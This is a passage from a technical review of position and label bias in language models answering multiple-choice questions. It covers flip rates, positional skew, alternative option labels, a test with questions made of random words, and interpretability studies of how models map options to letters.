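The pooled standard deviation turns out to be the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. Let $K$ be the number of options and $F$ the flip rate. Let $f(r)$ be the share of all answers that fall on position $r$, and $g(r)$ the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall there. A stable question puts exactly one answer at each position, so its share is $1/K$ everywhere. Averaging over stable and flipping questions gives

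$$f(r) = (1-F)\frac{1}{K} + F\,g(r).$$

Subtracting $1/K$ from both sides leaves

$$f(r)-\frac{1}{K} = F\left(g(r)-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

Every deviation from an even share is thus $F$ times the deviation among the flipping questions, and the same holds for the standard deviations:

$$\text{std}(f) = F \cdot \text{std}(g).$$

Suppose two models each answer 100 four-option questions in all four rotations of the options. Model X flips on 20 questions, and 55% of its answers to those questions are A. Model Y flips on 60, but only 35% of its answers to those are A. Each model's other answers to the questions it flips on are split evenly among B, C and D.

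| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to stable questions (A/B/C/D) | 80/80/80/80 | 40/40/40/40 |
| Answers to flipping questions (A/B/C/D) | 44/12/12/12 | 84/52/52/52 |
| All answers (A/B/C/D) | 124/92/92/92 | 124/92/92/92 |
| Flip rate | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Positional skew | 0.173 | 0.058 |
| Pooled standard deviation | 0.035 | 0.035 |

X and Y have identical letter totals, so no measure based only on those totals can distinguish them. But reordering the options can change Y's accuracy much more than X's. If a model's answer to a question is stable, it is either right in every rotation or wrong in every rotation, so the model's accuracy in two rotations can differ by at most its flip rate. That limit is 20 points for X and 60 for Y.

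Ok and colleagues found such cases when they tested 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks with a first-token readout. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physics, had nearly the same pooled standard deviation as Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a logic test, but with the opposite combination of the two factors. The researchers also compared base models with versions that had received further training. In 16% of the pairs where both measures clearly changed, the flip rate and the pooled standard deviation moved in opposite directions. The further-trained versions usually flipped less, but their remaining flips could lean more strongly towards particular letters.

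The identity is arithmetic and doesn't explain why a model flips or leans. It also requires a balanced set of orders, in which every option appears in every position equally often. With four random orders, the product typically differed from the pooled standard deviation by about a sixth.

### Accuracy at each position of the correct answer

Rotation also repairs RStd, because each recall now covers the same questions. Let $S$ be the share of questions that the model gets right in every rotation, and $h_j$ its accuracy on the flipping questions when their key is at position $j$. Its accuracy on the whole test with the key at $j$ is then

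$$A_j = S + F\,h_j.$$

Since $S$ is the same at every position, RStd equals $F \cdot \text{std}(h)$. The answer-moving test measures the placement range, which is the highest $A_j$ minus the lowest and equals $F$ times the range of $h$. In Zheng and colleagues' test of LLaMA-30B, the placement range was 27 points and the standard deviation was 9.7.

Because RStd also mixes two factors, it can make a model look steadier than it is. *A, B, C, or Stable?* calculated it over rotations on MMLU. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an RStd of only 0.4 points, against 2.0 for GPT-4.1 mini, but it changed its answer on slightly more of the questions (22.5% against 20.3%). Prompting Llama-3.1-8B to reason first left its flip rate at about 54% but cut its RStd from 5.6 to 0.8 points. Dividing RStd by the flip rate suggests that the spread of accuracy on the questions where its answer changed fell from about 10 points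 to 1.5, so reasoning made the changes more even across positions.

RStd and positional skew usually rank models similarly, but neither determines the other. For example, a model might answer the four versions of the planet question with A, C, C and A, alternating between Mars and Jupiter. It is right when Jupiter is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D, so the placement range on this question is 100 points. If Earth were the correct answer and the model gave the same letters, it would be wrong every time and the range would be zero, but the positional skew would be the same.

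### Accuracy, uncertainty and the flip rate

More accurate models tend to flip their answers less often. Ok and colleagues found a rank correlation of -0.95 between accuracy and flip rate across their models and benchmarks, where -1 would mean that one ranking exactly reverses the other. Accuracy correlated much more weakly with positional skew, at -0.33.

Part of the link is built in, because every flipping question produces at least one wrong answer. If $A$ is the average accuracy over all rotations, a test with $N$ questions has $NK(1-A)$ wrong answers, so the flip rate can't exceed

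$$\min\bigl(1,\; K(1-A)\bigr).$$

With four options, a model with 95% accuracy can change its answer on at most 20% of questions, and a model with 98% accuracy can do so on at most 8%. This limit is one reason strong models can seem unaffected by reordering on easy benchmarks.

Ok and colleagues checked how much of the correlation this ceiling could explain. For two-option tests, the ceiling alone would produce a correlation as strong as the measured -0.74. The same was true for four-option tests when accuracy was above 75%. At or below 75%, four-option tests have no ceiling, but the correlation was still -0.88. Something else must therefore link accuracy and flipping, at least for models that make many mistakes.

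Uncertainty is the most likely reason that answers change when the options are reordered, as Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suspected in 2023. They had no direct measure of GPT-4's confidence, so they asked it and InstructGPT whether more than one option could be "a highly probable answer". The models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. This is weak evidence on its own, since a model that answers yes for most questions, order-sensitive or not, would give the same result.

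Ok and colleagues had the probabilities the models gave each option, and compared the gap between the two most probable options in the original order. In a random pair of one flipping question and one stable question, the flipping question had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. Among questions that a model got wrong in every rotation, the figure was still 76%, so the gap provides information about flipping that accuracy doesn't.

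Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, measured certainty in a way that option order can't affect. They asked Qwen3-8B a separate yes-or-no question about each option and converted the results into probabilities. The model's tasks were to sort bank customers' requests and newsgroup posts into 20 categories. Shuffling the options once changed more than a third of the answers when the top option had a probability below 80%, but only 7% when it had at least 99.9%. For over 90% of the changed answers, the answer before or after the shuffle was among the model's top three options.

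With all 20 options in one list, however, the model gave its choice an average probability of at least 93% even on the questions where it was least certain. A high probability under one ordering is therefore poor evidence that the answer will stay the same when the options are shuffled. Huang and colleagues also found that the flip rate rose with the number of options, from about 5% with two options to between 17% and 19% with 20. Over the same range, the share of questions on which the model was at least 99.9% certain fell from 82% to 43%.

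These results fit the idea that a small preference for a position can tip a close decision, but they don't prove that uncertainty causes the flips. Uncertainty can't explain why the changed answers favour one letter over another.

### Letter preferences and positional skew

To explain the direction of the flips, Ok and colleagues estimated each model's letter prior, the probability it gives each letter regardless of the option's content. They estimated the prior on 5% of the questions and measured the positional skew on the rest. Models with a more uneven prior had a larger skew, even after accounting for accuracy.

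The changed answers also leaned towards the letters that the prior favoured. For four-option tests, the typical cosine similarity between this lean and the prior was 0.87, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity fell to -0.10 when the prior's values were assigned to the wrong letters. Correcting for the prior reduced the lean but barely changed the flip rate, which supports treating the two as separate problems.

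Because A is always first in these rotations, the results don't separate a preference for the letter from one for the position.

### Random changes in recent commercial models

A flip rate measures order sensitivity only if the model gives the same answer when the same prompt is repeated. The open models that Ok and colleagues tested met this condition, but three recent OpenAI models did not. They gave each OpenAI model 535 MMLU questions in four rotations of the answer options and then repeated the original order.

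| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Answers that differ between two calls, same order | Answers that differ between two calls, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |

When GPT-6 Luna was asked the same question again with the options in the same order, 16.8% of its answers changed. Reordering the options added about 4 percentage points to this repeat rate. For the other two models, reordering had no clear effect beyond random changes. GPT-6 Luna's flip rate was higher, at 34.2%, but it covers four calls while the repeat rate covers two. An answer has more chances to change over four calls, so comparing the two rates directly would exaggerate the effect of order.

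Huang and colleagues found stronger order sensitivity in GPT-6 Luna when they had it return a probability for each option. In their tests, it gave the same answers when requests were repeated, but shuffling the options once changed 27.7% of its answers on MMLU-Pro. Those questions are harder and have up to ten options, so the two results needn't conflict.

### Stable answers that are wrong

A model can have a flip rate of zero and still be wrong, like the model that always picks Saturn. *A, B, C, or Stable?* tested GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU questions without showing it the options, then used a program to match each answer to the option with the most similar text. Option order couldn't affect this procedure, so the flip rate was zero, but accuracy was only 46.7%, compared with 81.8% when the model chose from the list.

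A model can also be consistent but inaccurate when the prompt wording changes. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) compared small models' answers to medical questions under different prompt wordings. Google's Gemma 2 was the most consistent model and the least accurate, answering 33.0% to 43.5% of questions correctly, depending on the dataset.

Goliakova and colleagues propose worst accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right in every order tested. When the orders tested are rotations, this is the share $S$ from the formula above. Best accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in at least one order. The difference between the two is the gap that a best-and-worst search measures. Flips from one wrong option to another don't affect this gap, although they count towards the flip rate.

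### Measures with fewer orders or more detail

Rotating four options takes four runs of the test. Wei and colleagues use two, one with the options in their original order and one with the order reversed. Their fluctuation rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes between the two runs. When they reversed the options and left the letters in place, the rate on MMLU was 32% for PaLM 2 and 75% for LLaMA-2-7B. PaLM 2's rate was 15% on ARC, where its accuracy was higher.

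Comparing only the original and reversed orders can miss a strong bias. Reversal exchanges A with D and B with C, so if a model favours A and D equally over B and C, every option keeps the same advantage or disadvantage. The model then makes the same choice both times, and the fluctuation rate is zero. Rotation would expose the bias by moving options from the outer positions to the inner ones. Results from Ok and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem, because the part of a model's letter preference that survives reversal was on average about half as large as the whole.

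Goliakova and colleagues compared these shortcuts with the flip rate over every possible order, using ten models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The flip rate over rotations explained 95% of the variation in the full rate. The flip rate between the original and reversed orders explained 83%, and the rate between two random orders explained only 48%.

A model's answer can stay the same across all four rotations of the options but change in another order. In Ok and colleagues' tests, the average flip rate was 47% across all 24 orders of four options and 38% across the four rotations alone. The two rates ranked the results almost identically, so rotations still work well for comparing models.

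All these rates treat a question as changed or unchanged, whether the model gave one stray answer or switched constantly. *Look at the Text* (2024) instead shuffles each question several times and calculates the entropy of the answers:

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of runs in which the model gave answer $i$. The entropy is 0 if the answer never changes, about 0.81 if one answer in four differs, and 1 if the model splits evenly between two options.

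*Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) also measures changes in confidence. It calculates the variance of each option's probability across all orders, then averages these variances over the options. This detects a fall in an option's probability from 90% to 55% even if the model still chooses that option. But the full calculation requires the model's probabilities for every order, and a low score again doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows the answers. A model that gave each of four options a probability of 25% in every order would score a perfect zero without knowing any answers.

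## Changing or removing the option labels

Rotating the options moves their text, but the letter A stays in the first place. Suppose that a model's score for an option is the sum of three parts:

$$s = c_i + \lambda_\ell + \pi_p.$$

Here $c_i$ depends on the text of option $i$, $\lambda_\ell$ on its label and $\pi_p$ on its position. In an ordinary test the label A is always at position 1, so their effects always appear as the sum $\lambda_A + \pi_1$. If one model has a bonus of 2 for the letter A and an otherwise identical model has a bonus of 2 for the first position, they will answer every question the same way in all 24 orders. Reordering the options while the letters stay fixed therefore can't separate label bias from position bias.

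To separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position, an evaluator has to change the labels. The evaluator can shuffle the letters against the positions, so that the planet question reads "B. Mars; D. Jupiter; A. Earth; C. Saturn". A model that picks the letter A when unsure now picks Earth, and a model that picks the first option picks Mars. The evaluator can also use different symbols, which removes any preference for "A", although the model may prefer one of the new symbols instead. A third method is to drop the labels. Any preference that remains must come from position, but the model no longer has a letter to answer with, so the evaluator also has to change how the answer is read.

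### The case for label bias

Zheng and colleagues tried all of these edits on GPT-3.5-turbo. They measured bias with RStd, the standard deviation of the recalls.

| Labels | Accuracy, MMLU | Accuracy, ARC | RStd, MMLU | RStd, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 67.2% | 84.3% | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| Capitals in brackets | 66.5% | 82.4% | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| Small letters | 67.0% | 83.1% | 6.8 | 2.1 |
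| Numbers | 65.8% | 82.3% | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Shuffled capitals | 63.9% | 80.3% | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| No labels | 66.7% | 84.9% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Shuffling the letters hardly changed their RStd. If the bias followed position, shuffling would have spread it evenly over all four letters and brought the RStd down towards zero. Removing the letters eliminated most of the imbalance and barely reduced accuracy. Zheng and colleagues also removed the labels for 19 other models. Across all 20 models, RStd fell by an average of 6.4 points on MMLU, 5.1 on ARC and 6.2 on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge. They concluded that label bias is the main cause of selection bias, and that position bias exists but varies irregularly between models and tasks.

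This conclusion fits GPT-3.5-turbo better than the other models. The average RStd on MMLU was 12.4 before the labels were removed, so about half of the imbalance remained. Some of that remainder comes from differences in difficulty between questions whose correct answers are in different positions, rather than from position bias. The RStd of LLaMA-30B, whose accuracy varied by 27 points in the answer-moving test, fell only from 8.5 to 7.0. RStd rose slightly for Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, possibly because their label bias and position bias had partly cancelled each other out.

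The removal test also changes how answers are obtained. With labels, Zheng and colleagues used the first-token readout for the open models. Without labels, they still listed the options in the prompt but compared the probabilities of their full texts, adjusted for length, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write out the whole option. A fall in RStd could therefore come from the missing letters or from the change in method.

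Alzahrani and colleagues also questioned the shuffling test. They repeated it on their own models, moving each option together with its letter, and found that the change in RStd varied so much between models that the test couldn't rule out position bias. They then replaced the letters with rare symbols, shuffled those, and still found a bias towards particular symbols. Label bias is therefore well supported as one cause, but its share of the total bias seems to depend on the model.

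Without worked examples in the prompt, removing the labels lowered average accuracy by 2.1 points on MMLU, 2.9 on ARC and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA. With five examples, removing the labels raised it by 1.2, 1.6 and 4.0 points. Fourteen of the 20 models improved on MMLU with five examples, although Zheng and colleagues describe the gains as exceptions. The examples probably helped by showing the models that they should answer by repeating an option's text. If so, much of the loss without examples came from an unfamiliar format.

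### Symbol binding

Answering with a label requires symbol binding, because the model has to find the right option and also produce the symbol that stands for it. In an example from Robinson and colleagues, GPT-3 sees the options pizza, lollipop and French beans and answers A, for pizza. When pizza and French beans swap places, it still answers A, which now stands for French beans. (*When Models Decide and When They Bind*, from 2026, presents evidence that models represent the winning option before its symbol.)

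Robinson and colleagues measure binding with a consistency test. They show the model a question in all $n!$ orders of its $n$ options, always with the same letters in the same places, and count how often it chooses each option. The score, which they call the proportion of plurality agreement (PPA), is the share of orders that produced the most frequent choice, averaged over $N$ questions:

$$\text{PPA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\max_i \frac{m_{q,i}}{n!},$$

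where $m_{q,i}$ is the number of orders in which the model chose option $i$ for question $q$. If a model picks Jupiter in 18 of the 24 orders, its score on the planet question is 75%. The key doesn't enter into the score.

The baseline for four options is 25%, the score of a model that always answers A, since each option appears at A in a quarter of the orders. A model that guesses at random each time scores a little over a third, because it will usually pick one option more often than the others by chance.

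The largest InstructGPT model and Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code, had by far the highest consistency on 100 elementary science questions from OpenBookQA. GPT-3 was about half as consistent, and GPT-2's consistency was close to 25%. Worked examples helped all the models. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code may teach binding because programs constantly use short names and index numbers to refer to stored values. But CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, was hardly more consistent than GPT-2, so training on code alone doesn't seem to be enough.

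A weak binder can lose a lot of accuracy when it has to answer with letters. With five examples, GPT-3 got 41.4% of the OpenBookQA questions right when it answered with letters, and 57.4% with the best form of cloze scoring, which needs no letters. Codex did better with letters, scoring 83.0% compared with 65.6% for cloze scoring. Testing GPT-3 only with letters would therefore have underestimated its knowledge by at least 16 points.

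A low consistency score doesn't prove weak binding, however. The letters stay in the same order, so a model that links options to letters perfectly but favours the first position would also score badly, as would one that rates two options almost equally. Training may not fix weak binding. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) found that selection bias remained after models were fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions, and attributed the bias to weak binding.

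### Other symbols in place of A, B, C and D

Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the option letters with two other sets of symbols: common signs ($, &, # and @) and rare characters with no natural order, such as § and a Cyrillic letter. Every model they tested lost accuracy on MMLU with both sets, and most became more biased. A bias toward the letter A alone should have disappeared when the letter was removed.

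The new symbols also changed the ranking of the models. The order stayed the same for 69% of model pairs with the common symbols and 73% with the rare ones. Yi-6B fell from third in the original ranking to seventh or eighth with the rare symbols.

Less unusual labels can also cause problems. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, tested five open models with letters, Roman numerals, ordinary numbers and the labels x1 to x4. These are their results on MMLU.

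| Model | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36.5% | 25.5% | 37.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.1% | 42.6% | 47.5% | 47.6% |
| Llama-2-70B | 62.6% | 61.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.1% | 58.5% | 59.9% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.3% | 43.2% | 56.5% | 56.1% |

Yang, Jian and Li also used two reading-comprehension sets, RACE-Middle and RACE-High. The largest gap was on RACE-Middle, where Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 80.4% with letters to 54.5% with Roman numerals. They put the average gap between the best and worst labels at about 10 points.

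Most of that gap comes from the Roman numerals, which gave the lowest accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. Across all 15, the gap averages about 12 points with the Roman numerals and less than 4 without them. Yang, Jian and Li suggest that a model may take "i" for the pronoun "I". The result is therefore stronger evidence that Roman numerals are poor labels for these models than that any change of label lowers accuracy by 10 points. The exception is Llama-2-7B, the weakest of the five models, which scored 8 points lower with ordinary numbers than with letters on the two reading sets.

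Larger models were generally less affected, and Llama-2-70B never had a gap of more than 5 points. More recent models may also be less affected by relabelling. Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues (2025) tested models including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 on *MORABLES*, a benchmark that asks for the moral of a fable. Renaming the labels had little effect on the results, although some of the open-weight models still showed label bias.

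### Unfamiliar labels as a harder task

A person who knows that Jupiter is the heaviest planet can still pick it when the options are numbered with Roman numerals. A model that knows the answer may fail to, because unfamiliar labels can make it harder to bind the answer to its label. A drop in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the model lacks the knowledge.

Llama-2-7B, for example, scored 46.9% on RACE-Middle with letters and 26.0% with Roman numerals, about the same as guessing. Only the labels changed, so the model can't have understood the passages, questions and options in one case and not in the other. Yang, Jian and Li also recovered most of the loss on MMLU without teaching the model anything. They adjusted the activity of 32 attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) while the model was running, which raised its accuracy with Roman numerals from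 25.5% to 35.9%. A single worked example raised it only to 27.6%.

A model that had memorised answer letters could show a similar drop, because remembering that the answer is B doesn't help when no option is labelled B. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that Yi-6B may have adapted to the benchmark's style, but they couldn't check because its training data isn't public.

Trivial questions with the same labels would help to distinguish these explanations. An evaluator could list four planets under the new symbols and ask which symbol stands next to the word "Jupiter". A model that fails this test has a binding problem, and its benchmark score with those symbols reveals little about its knowledge. If it passes but still loses many points on the benchmark, memorised letters become a more plausible explanation. (Binding could still break down on longer questions, so the test isn't conclusive.)

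A binding failure matters when a model has to fill in numbered forms, but it makes the score misleading on a test of knowledge such as WMDP.

### The space before the answer letter

Even with the letters A to D, the evaluator has to choose which tokens to compare. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" and "D" with a space in front of it are different tokens. The evaluator can end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the letters that include a space, or type the space after the colon and compare the bare letters. The two prompts look the same to a reader. Zheng and colleagues attach the space to the letter, while *Look at the Text* puts it in the prompt.

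*Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions on 15 open models. Attaching the space to the letter raised every model's MMLU accuracy, by between 0.1 and 2.5 points, and changed which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen2.5-72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with bare letters, but trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% with the space attached. The largest gain was 11.7 points, for Qwen2.5-72B on one of five other benchmarks. A likely reason is that a space and the letter after it normally form one token, so a prompt that ends in a separate space is unusual input for the model.

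For Llama 3.1 8B, the space mattered more than the order of the options. Across the original order and five random shuffles, the model's accuracy varied by about one point, with or without the space attached. Attaching the space raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2.5 points in each order. It also improved calibration, meaning that the model's probabilities matched its actual accuracy more closely.

Whether the space is attached to the label can even reverse the result of swapping letters for numbers. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.2% on MMLU with the labels 1 to 4 either way, because its vocabulary always separates a space from a digit. With letters, it scored 61.5% without the attached space and 63.9% with it. Numbers therefore did better than letters only when the space was not attached, so a difference of one or two points between two sets of labels means very little unless the study reports how it treated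 the space.

The effect depends on reading the answer from a single token. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned before answering, the gain in accuracy shrank to half a point and was no longer statistically significant.

### Questions made of random words

Worked examples introduce another kind of letter effect. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) built a test called NonsenseQA to measure it. Each of its 1,000 questions is a string of five to twenty random words, followed by four options of one to six random words. The correct option is chosen at random, and the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Because the questions are meaningless, a model should get 25%.

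Nowak and colleagues tested 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, giving them five worked examples each time. They modified the answer-moving test by placing the correct answers to the examples at the same letter as the correct answer to the test question. When every example has the answer C, so does the test question, and a model can score 100% by copying the letter.

Many of the models copied the pattern. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 95.4% over the runs and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade-8B averaged 95.2%. The average over all 13 models was 67%, and even the lowest, Ministral-3-8B, reached 40%. The written reasoning of gpt-oss-20b explicitly mentioned the examples' answers, while other models, such as Qwen3-8B, followed the pattern without mentioning it.

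(Nowak and colleagues write that accuracy was about 25% when the answers stood in random order, but their table gives 34% to 99% for the original order. The averages in that table cover only four runs, so the column probably contains one of the four fixed-letter runs by mistake. Without a pattern in the examples, no model could predict a randomly chosen answer.)

To score 95% on this test, a model has to switch letters from run to run, so the score doesn't indicate a fixed preference for any letter. Copying is also a sensible strategy for a meaningless question, because the examples contain the only available clue. But models also copy on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano scored 63.9% in the original order and as much as 94.4% when the answers to the examples and the question shared a letter. The test shows how much such a pattern can inflate a score. It doesn't measure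 inflation in published scores, because ordinary benchmarks don't line up their answers this way.

### Identical dashes and full-text answers

Nowak and colleagues propose a protocol that replaces the option letters with identical dashes and tells the model to finish by repeating the text of its chosen option exactly. A program extracts this final answer, and a small language model selects the option closest to it in meaning. The tested model can reason before it answers, and the evaluator doesn't need access to its probabilities. In their timing test, the procedure took 3% longer than the standard one.

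On NonsenseQA, the protocol lowered average accuracy from 67% to 35%. Most models ended up fairly close to chance, but gpt-oss-20b still averaged 54% and Nemotron-Cascade-8B 49%. These models could presumably still use the position of the answers in the examples, which dashes don't hide.

Because the protocol changes both the labels and the way of answering, Nowak and colleagues also tested each change alone. Keeping the letters but asking for the full text of the answer brought six of the 13 models close to chance, compared with eight for the complete protocol. Replacing the letters with dashes but still asking for a letter, which makes the model count down the list to find option C, helped less. The way of answering therefore mattered more than the labels. Zheng and colleagues' removal test also changed both, so its result may partly reflect the new way of answering, although copying a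 letter from examples isn't the same as preferring one without any examples.

On real benchmarks, Nowak and colleagues measured how much each model's accuracy varied between the original order and the runs with the correct answer at a fixed position. Across 13 models and five benchmarks, the variance with dashes was typically about a third of the variance with letters (the geometric mean of the ratios was 0.33). The standard deviation, measured in percentage points, therefore fell by a little over 40%.

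The table shows this ratio for each benchmark, along with accuracy averaged over the 13 models. INCLUDE is a collection of exam questions in many languages, and the ones used here are French, German, Italian and Spanish.

| Benchmark | Variance ratio | Letters, all runs | Dashes, all runs | Letters, original order | Dashes, original order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.11 | 79.3% | 74.7% | 73.5% | 74.0% |
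| INCLUDE | 0.23 | 67.6% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 64.0% |
| ARC | 0.33 | 90.9% | 88.7% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| GPQA | 0.49 | 37.3% | 36.2% | 38.6% | 36.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.99 | 49.7% | 46.0% | 55.4% | 52.9% |

The threefold reduction in variance was not uniform across benchmarks. Variance fell to about a ninth on CommonsenseQA and didn't fall at all on MMLU-Pro. Some of the reduction comes from the design of the test, because the fixed-position runs again put the correct answers to the examples in the same position as the correct answer to the question. Nowak and colleagues left the examples unchanged only on GPQA, where the variance roughly halved. This is probably the fairest estimate of the protocol's effect in an ordinary evaluation.

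Replacing the letters with dashes lowered average accuracy by 1 to 5 points over all runs, but the scores with letters include points that models gained by copying from the examples. In the original order, where the examples don't reveal the answer, the drop almost disappears on CommonsenseQA, INCLUDE and ARC. It is still about 2.5 points on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the two hardest sets.

Individual models can lose much more. On GPQA in the original order, gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.7% to 36.4%. Nowak and colleagues don't explain this drop. The matching step might contribute, since a program that compares meanings can rate two technical options as nearly identical when they differ only in a number. The choice of matching program made little difference in their checks on CommonsenseQA, but the options there are short everyday words. Repeating a long option exactly could also be harder than naming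 a letter, which would be another form of the objection about unfamiliar labels.

Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol doesn't try to remove position bias. On MMLU-Pro, the models scored about 7 points higher with the options in their original order than on average over all runs, even though every option had the same dash in front of it.

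## Where the preference for a letter or position comes from

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual explanations for label bias and position bias: the token A is more common in English than D, and a model may favour the last option because it is the most recent. D was always the last option in the benchmark, so the results can't show whether some models avoided it because of its letter or its position. Other researchers have therefore examined what happens inside models or changed how they train them.

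### Reading and changing internal states

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has an internal state, a long list of numbers. Attention heads pass information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's state separately. The last token's state in the final layer determines the probabilities for the next token.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a model's internal state. It multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight and adds up the results. If a probe can predict the correct option on questions it wasn't trained on, the state contains that information in a simple form. But this is only a correlation, and the model may never use the information. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) found a correlation of -0.95 that seemed to show that a measure of social bias in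 attention heads was tracking response length, but an experiment that varied length separately ruled this out.

Activation patching tests whether a state affects the answer. Suppose a model answers the planet question correctly with Jupiter at B, and the researcher saves its internal states. The researcher then runs the question with Jupiter at C, but replaces one state with the saved state from the first run. If the model now answers B, that state carries information that determines the letter. The usual measure is

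$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}}-\ell_{\text{second}}},$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score for the first run's letter, before conversion into a probability. A result of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the score from the first run.

### Choosing an option and then finding its letter

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt used both tools in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They studied Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 questions from ARC's Easy set and 100 trivial ones, such as "This object is white. What color is this object?" Every prompt ended with "Answer: (", so the next token should be the letter.

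One kind of probe was trained on the line break after each option to predict whether that option was correct. It worked better in deeper layers. Although it was trained only on science questions, it also identified the right colour every time in the middle and late layers.

Another probe predicted which of the four options was the winner. At the line break after the last option, it could do this from the middle layers, before the model had processed the word "Answer". At the answer prompt, the probe predicted poorly until the late layers, where its accuracy rose sharply.

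This probe could have been detecting either the winning option's position or its letter. To find out which, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the option texts in order, and did not retrain the probe. If the second option is correct and is now labeled D, a probe that detects position would still indicate the second option, while one that detects the letter would predict D.

After the last option, the probe could identify the position of the option the model chose, but not its new letter. Just before the answer, it could identify the letter almost perfectly, but no longer the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option and later link it to its letter.

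The patching results support only part of this account. Replacing the part of the state that the winner probe reads had a strong effect at the final bracket, but almost none after the last option or at the word "Answer". The evidence that the model settles on a winner right after the last option is therefore correlational. The model could instead keep a separate mark on each option and collect those marks when it answers.

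Another experiment by Wong and colleagues fits this alternative. They took the signal for "this option is correct" from one run and patched it onto the option with the same letter in another run, where that option was wrong. This scored 0.75 to 0.87 on the patching measure for Llama and 0.38 to 0.45 for Qwen, so the signal does influence the answer. When they matched the options by text instead, the patch didn't restore the first run's answer. They take the contrast as a sign that the signal is tied to the letter. A simpler explanation is that matching by text puts the signal back on an option that already has it.

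If the account is right, a preference for a position could arise while the model compares the options, and a preference for a letter while it looks up the label. Wong and colleagues didn't test this, because they left selection bias out of their study. They found that shuffling the letters substantially changed the label states of Qwen3-8B, while Llama's mostly followed the order of the list. Models may therefore differ in how much they mix position and letter. The account may not hold for larger models or for chain-of-thought, because both models are small, the tasks are easy, and neither model wrote out its reasoning.

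### Attention heads that find the letter

Earlier studies focused on the last token before the answer. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They found that 32 of its 5,120 attention heads, together with 13 MLPs, accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter on six MMLU subjects. Patching these 45 components together recovered almost all of the model's performance, which is causal evidence that they matter.

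Lieberum and colleagues call some of these components "correct letter" heads. Each attends from the last token to the letter of the correct option and copies that letter into the answer. It seems to find the letter by combining two features, one that marks a label and one that marks the nth item in a list. This explanation worked only partly when random letters replaced A to D. The heads get some of their information from an earlier head, which carries it from the text of the correct option to the last token. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that also attend mainly to the text of the options rather than their letters.

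Smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the last step. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 32% on MMLU when Lieberum and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option texts, but 26% when it had to give a letter. It also did no better than chance on a task that only required finding the option containing a given token.

Wiegreffe and colleagues used patching to find the layers where the letter is determined. In Olmo 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, copying the last token's state at layer 24 was enough to switch the answer from one letter to another. A single attention head in that layer was responsible for the effect. With the labels Q, Z, R and X, the switch happened only at layer 29. Before that layer, the model's states favoured A to D, even though none of those letters labelled an option. This late correction could explain why some models do poorly with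 unusual labels.

Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may encode the answer's position and layer 29 the symbol at that position. This resembles the two steps in Wong and colleagues' account, although here both happen at the last token. The patching experiments used only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions. The results therefore show how the model gets from an option to its letter when it answers correctly, but not why it prefers a letter when it is unsure.

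### The preference for A in GPT-2

Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, looked for the source of the bias. They tested the four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on questions whose correct answer was never A. On the ARC benchmark, the share of questions the models still answered with A ranged from 55% (the smallest model) to 98% (the second largest).

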